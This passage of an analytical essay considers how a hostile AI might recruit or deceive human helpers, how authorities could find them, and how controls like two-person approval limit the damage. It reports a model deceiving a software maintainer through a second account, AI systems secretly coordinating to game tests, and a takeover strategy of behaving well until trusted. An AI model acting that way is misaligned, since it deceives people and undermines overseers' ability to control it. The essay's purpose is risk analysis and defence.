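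The differences point in both directions, and the evidence for most of them comes from other kinds of clandestine work.

| How helpers would differ | Effect on the search | Evidenced or conjectured? |
|---|---|---|
| Their acts could look lawful | Harder | Evidenced for small errands, conjectured for serious help |
| They could hold trusted posts | Harder | Evidenced for spies, conjectured for helpers |
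| They might need no weapons | Harder | Evidenced for spies, conjectured for helpers |
| They would have little need to boast | Harder | Conjectured |
| They might never meet an accomplice | Harder | Evidenced for saboteurs recruited online, conjectured for helpers |
| They would have a capable director | Harder | Evidenced for foreign states, conjectured for AI |
| They would have few sympathisers | Easier | Conjectured |
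| They would have to reach a short list of sensitive places | Easier | Conjectured |
| The authorities would have greater resources once they recognised the threat | Easier | Evidenced for terrorism and state threats, conjectured for AI |

AI agents can already pay people to run errands. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where agents post physical tasks. One advertisement asked for somebody to meet the agent's user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. The police would have no interest in such an errand, or in much else that a hostile AI might want, such as a lease or a delivery. Krook also argues that AI agents could soon organise serious crimes this way, but that is a forecast.

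The claim that helpers wouldn't boast is perhaps the weakest in the table. A helper who wanted only money would have good reason to keep quiet, but one who believed that AI should rule might want to convert his friends. Lone-actor terrorists have often had family or friends who knew what they intended to do. Helpers who acted out of conviction might therefore be easier to find than those who acted for money.

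Recent AI systems have shown both initiative and clumsiness, which bears on how well an AI could direct human helpers. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast about a model that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project during a security test. When the project's human maintainer objected, the model created a second account to vouch for the code, but the maintainer still refused. In another incident described on the podcast, AI systems inside OpenAI secretly used a software tool to leave one another notes that would help them score well on tests, and staff took more than a month to notice.

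Both incidents involved systems trying to do well on a test, so they are weak evidence about a takeover. The software project is more relevant to human helpers, because the model needed a person's cooperation and tried to get it by deception, which a more capable model might have done more convincingly.

#### A short list of sensitive places

Searching for an AI's human helpers is much easier if few people sympathise with it and only certain jobs are useful to it. Suppose 50,000 people hold jobs in which one person could do exceptional damage, for instance at leading AI companies or in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. If one person in a million is willing to help the AI, the chance that any of the 50,000 is willing is only about one in 20.

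Screening would also be more manageable. The imaginary screen that wrongly flagged about 50,000 people in a country of 50 million adults would wrongly flag about 50 in this group, few enough that a security service could look carefully at all of them.

But people who work closely with AI may be much more sympathetic to it than the public. If one in 1,000 of them were willing, the list would contain 50 potential helpers. An AI could also try to recruit people who had never sympathised with it by paying or threatening them. The list is short only for help that requires special access; almost anyone with a clean record can rent a warehouse, for example.

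More resources would help in either case, though Kaplan's model implies that each extra agent would help less than the last. A society that feared an AI takeover could afford to hire many agents, but it would need to recognise the danger early enough to train them and learn what to look for.

### Would people agree in time that the AI was hostile?

Wartime Britain united against an enemy that everyone recognized, but a hostile AI might never declare its hostility. People could still be arguing about its intentions when it no longer needed human help.

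People already disagree about the danger of AI in general. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) cites this estimate and replies that he worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. Someone who agreed with Franzen would watch governments and criminals rather than the AI systems that worry Hubinger.

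ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that researchers were especially alarmed that summer by runaway AI agents, which got onto the internet and in at least one case coordinated with one another there. Steckler agrees that such incidents deserve serious concern, but doubts that they are the first steps towards an AI overthrowing governments by force.

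A misaligned AI could also choose not to provide any evidence. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, suggested in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that its best strategy might be to do nothing wrong. If it was helpful and honest for long enough, people would put it in charge of more and more. It would need no secret helpers because people would be helping it openly, and society would have nothing to unite against.

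Greenblatt expects that if the AI did slip up, companies might train away the visible misbehaviour without fixing its cause. Incidents would then become rarer but more severe, and the United States and China might both carry on because neither wanted to fall behind. An AI assigned to report on the others might raise the alarm, but the people who investigated might not understand what they found.

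Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Greenblatt, found it hard to believe that society would carry on after an AI had killed 1,000 people to increase a company's profits. Patel is probably right that an obvious disaster would unite people faster than any argument could. Greenblatt replied that governments might still decide they could manage the problem. Neither can point to a close precedent, but Patel's case depends on a disaster that people clearly blame on the AI, which a careful AI would try to avoid causing.

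#### Who might dissent?

Even after most people had recognised the threat, some might prefer the AI's aims, or hate their own government more than they feared the AI. Others might be attached to the AI itself. 80,000 Hours lists intense bonds between humans and AIs among the problems researchers could track, because they could aid a takeover. A person who loved an AI companion might see those who wanted to switch it off as the aggressors. Hans Haupt sheltered his son during a war against the country that had sent the son, and some people might feel a similar loyalty to an AI.

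Governments and companies could also help a hostile AI. The AI could offer one of them an advantage over rivals, and the leaders might accept without thinking they were betraying anyone. They might believe that they controlled the AI, and that a rival would take the offer if they didn't.

Human unity might not be enough in any case. Karnofsky is fairly hopeful that the side with 90 per cent of the resources usually wins, but he counts AI systems among those resources. In his hopeful scenario, several responsible companies use their own AIs to detect and counter rogue ones. If most of the world's AI systems were on the other side, a completely united humanity could still be much the weaker side.

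### Would helpers know whom they were serving?

Someone who unknowingly works for a hostile AI could be as useful to it as a willing helper. Krook compares the AI to the mastermind in a heist film, who tells each member of the team only what they need to know. People hired for single tasks might not realise they were part of a crime, and the law generally treats someone who doesn't know this as an "innocent agent".

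Unity does little to prevent unwitting help. Someone who opposes hostile AI as strongly as anyone else may still deliver a parcel for one. He has nothing to confess to his family and no reason to act suspiciously, so most methods of finding terrorists don't apply to him.

But he also has no reason to protect the AI once he learns the truth, and may go to the police, as one of the drivers did at RAF Fairford. The software maintainer didn't need to know that an AI was behind the request to refuse it, because the code itself was harmful. People can often refuse a task because of what it would do, without settling any argument about AI.

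Greenblatt argues that a leader who wants something villainous done has to get human staff to do it, and some of them will drag their feet, refuse or tell somebody outside. He was talking mainly about governments that might replace their staff with obedient AIs, but the same check would slow a hostile AI that depended on human employees. The check gets weaker as AI takes over more of their work.

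Many people would have suspicions without knowing the truth. A man who gets a generous fee to act for a client he has never met may suspect fraud, decide not to ask, and never consider that the client might be an AI. Krook proposes holding hired people strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so they could be guilty without intending harm. This would give them a reason to ask questions before accepting a job, but it could also discourage them from going to the police afterwards if they feared prosecution.

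### Finding helpers or limiting what they can do

Limiting each person's power works even if nobody knows who the helpers are. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes that AI companies adopt internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly change what a model is trained to do, and that a third party check that they comply. Suppose one in 1,000 people with access to such a system would help a hostile AI. If every dangerous change needs the approval of a second person, picked at random, the chance that both would help is about one in a million, a thousandth of the chance for one person. Catching 80 per cent of helpers, by comparison, cuts the number at large to a fifth. The benefit of a second approval is much smaller if colleagues approve requests without reading them, or if the AI can deceive both people with the same story. The controls also would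 not affect somebody who leases a building for an AI in his own name. The authorities would still have to search for people giving help that any member of the public could give. But in the few places where one person could do the most damage, limiting everyone's power is probably more reliable than trying to identify the person who would misuse it.
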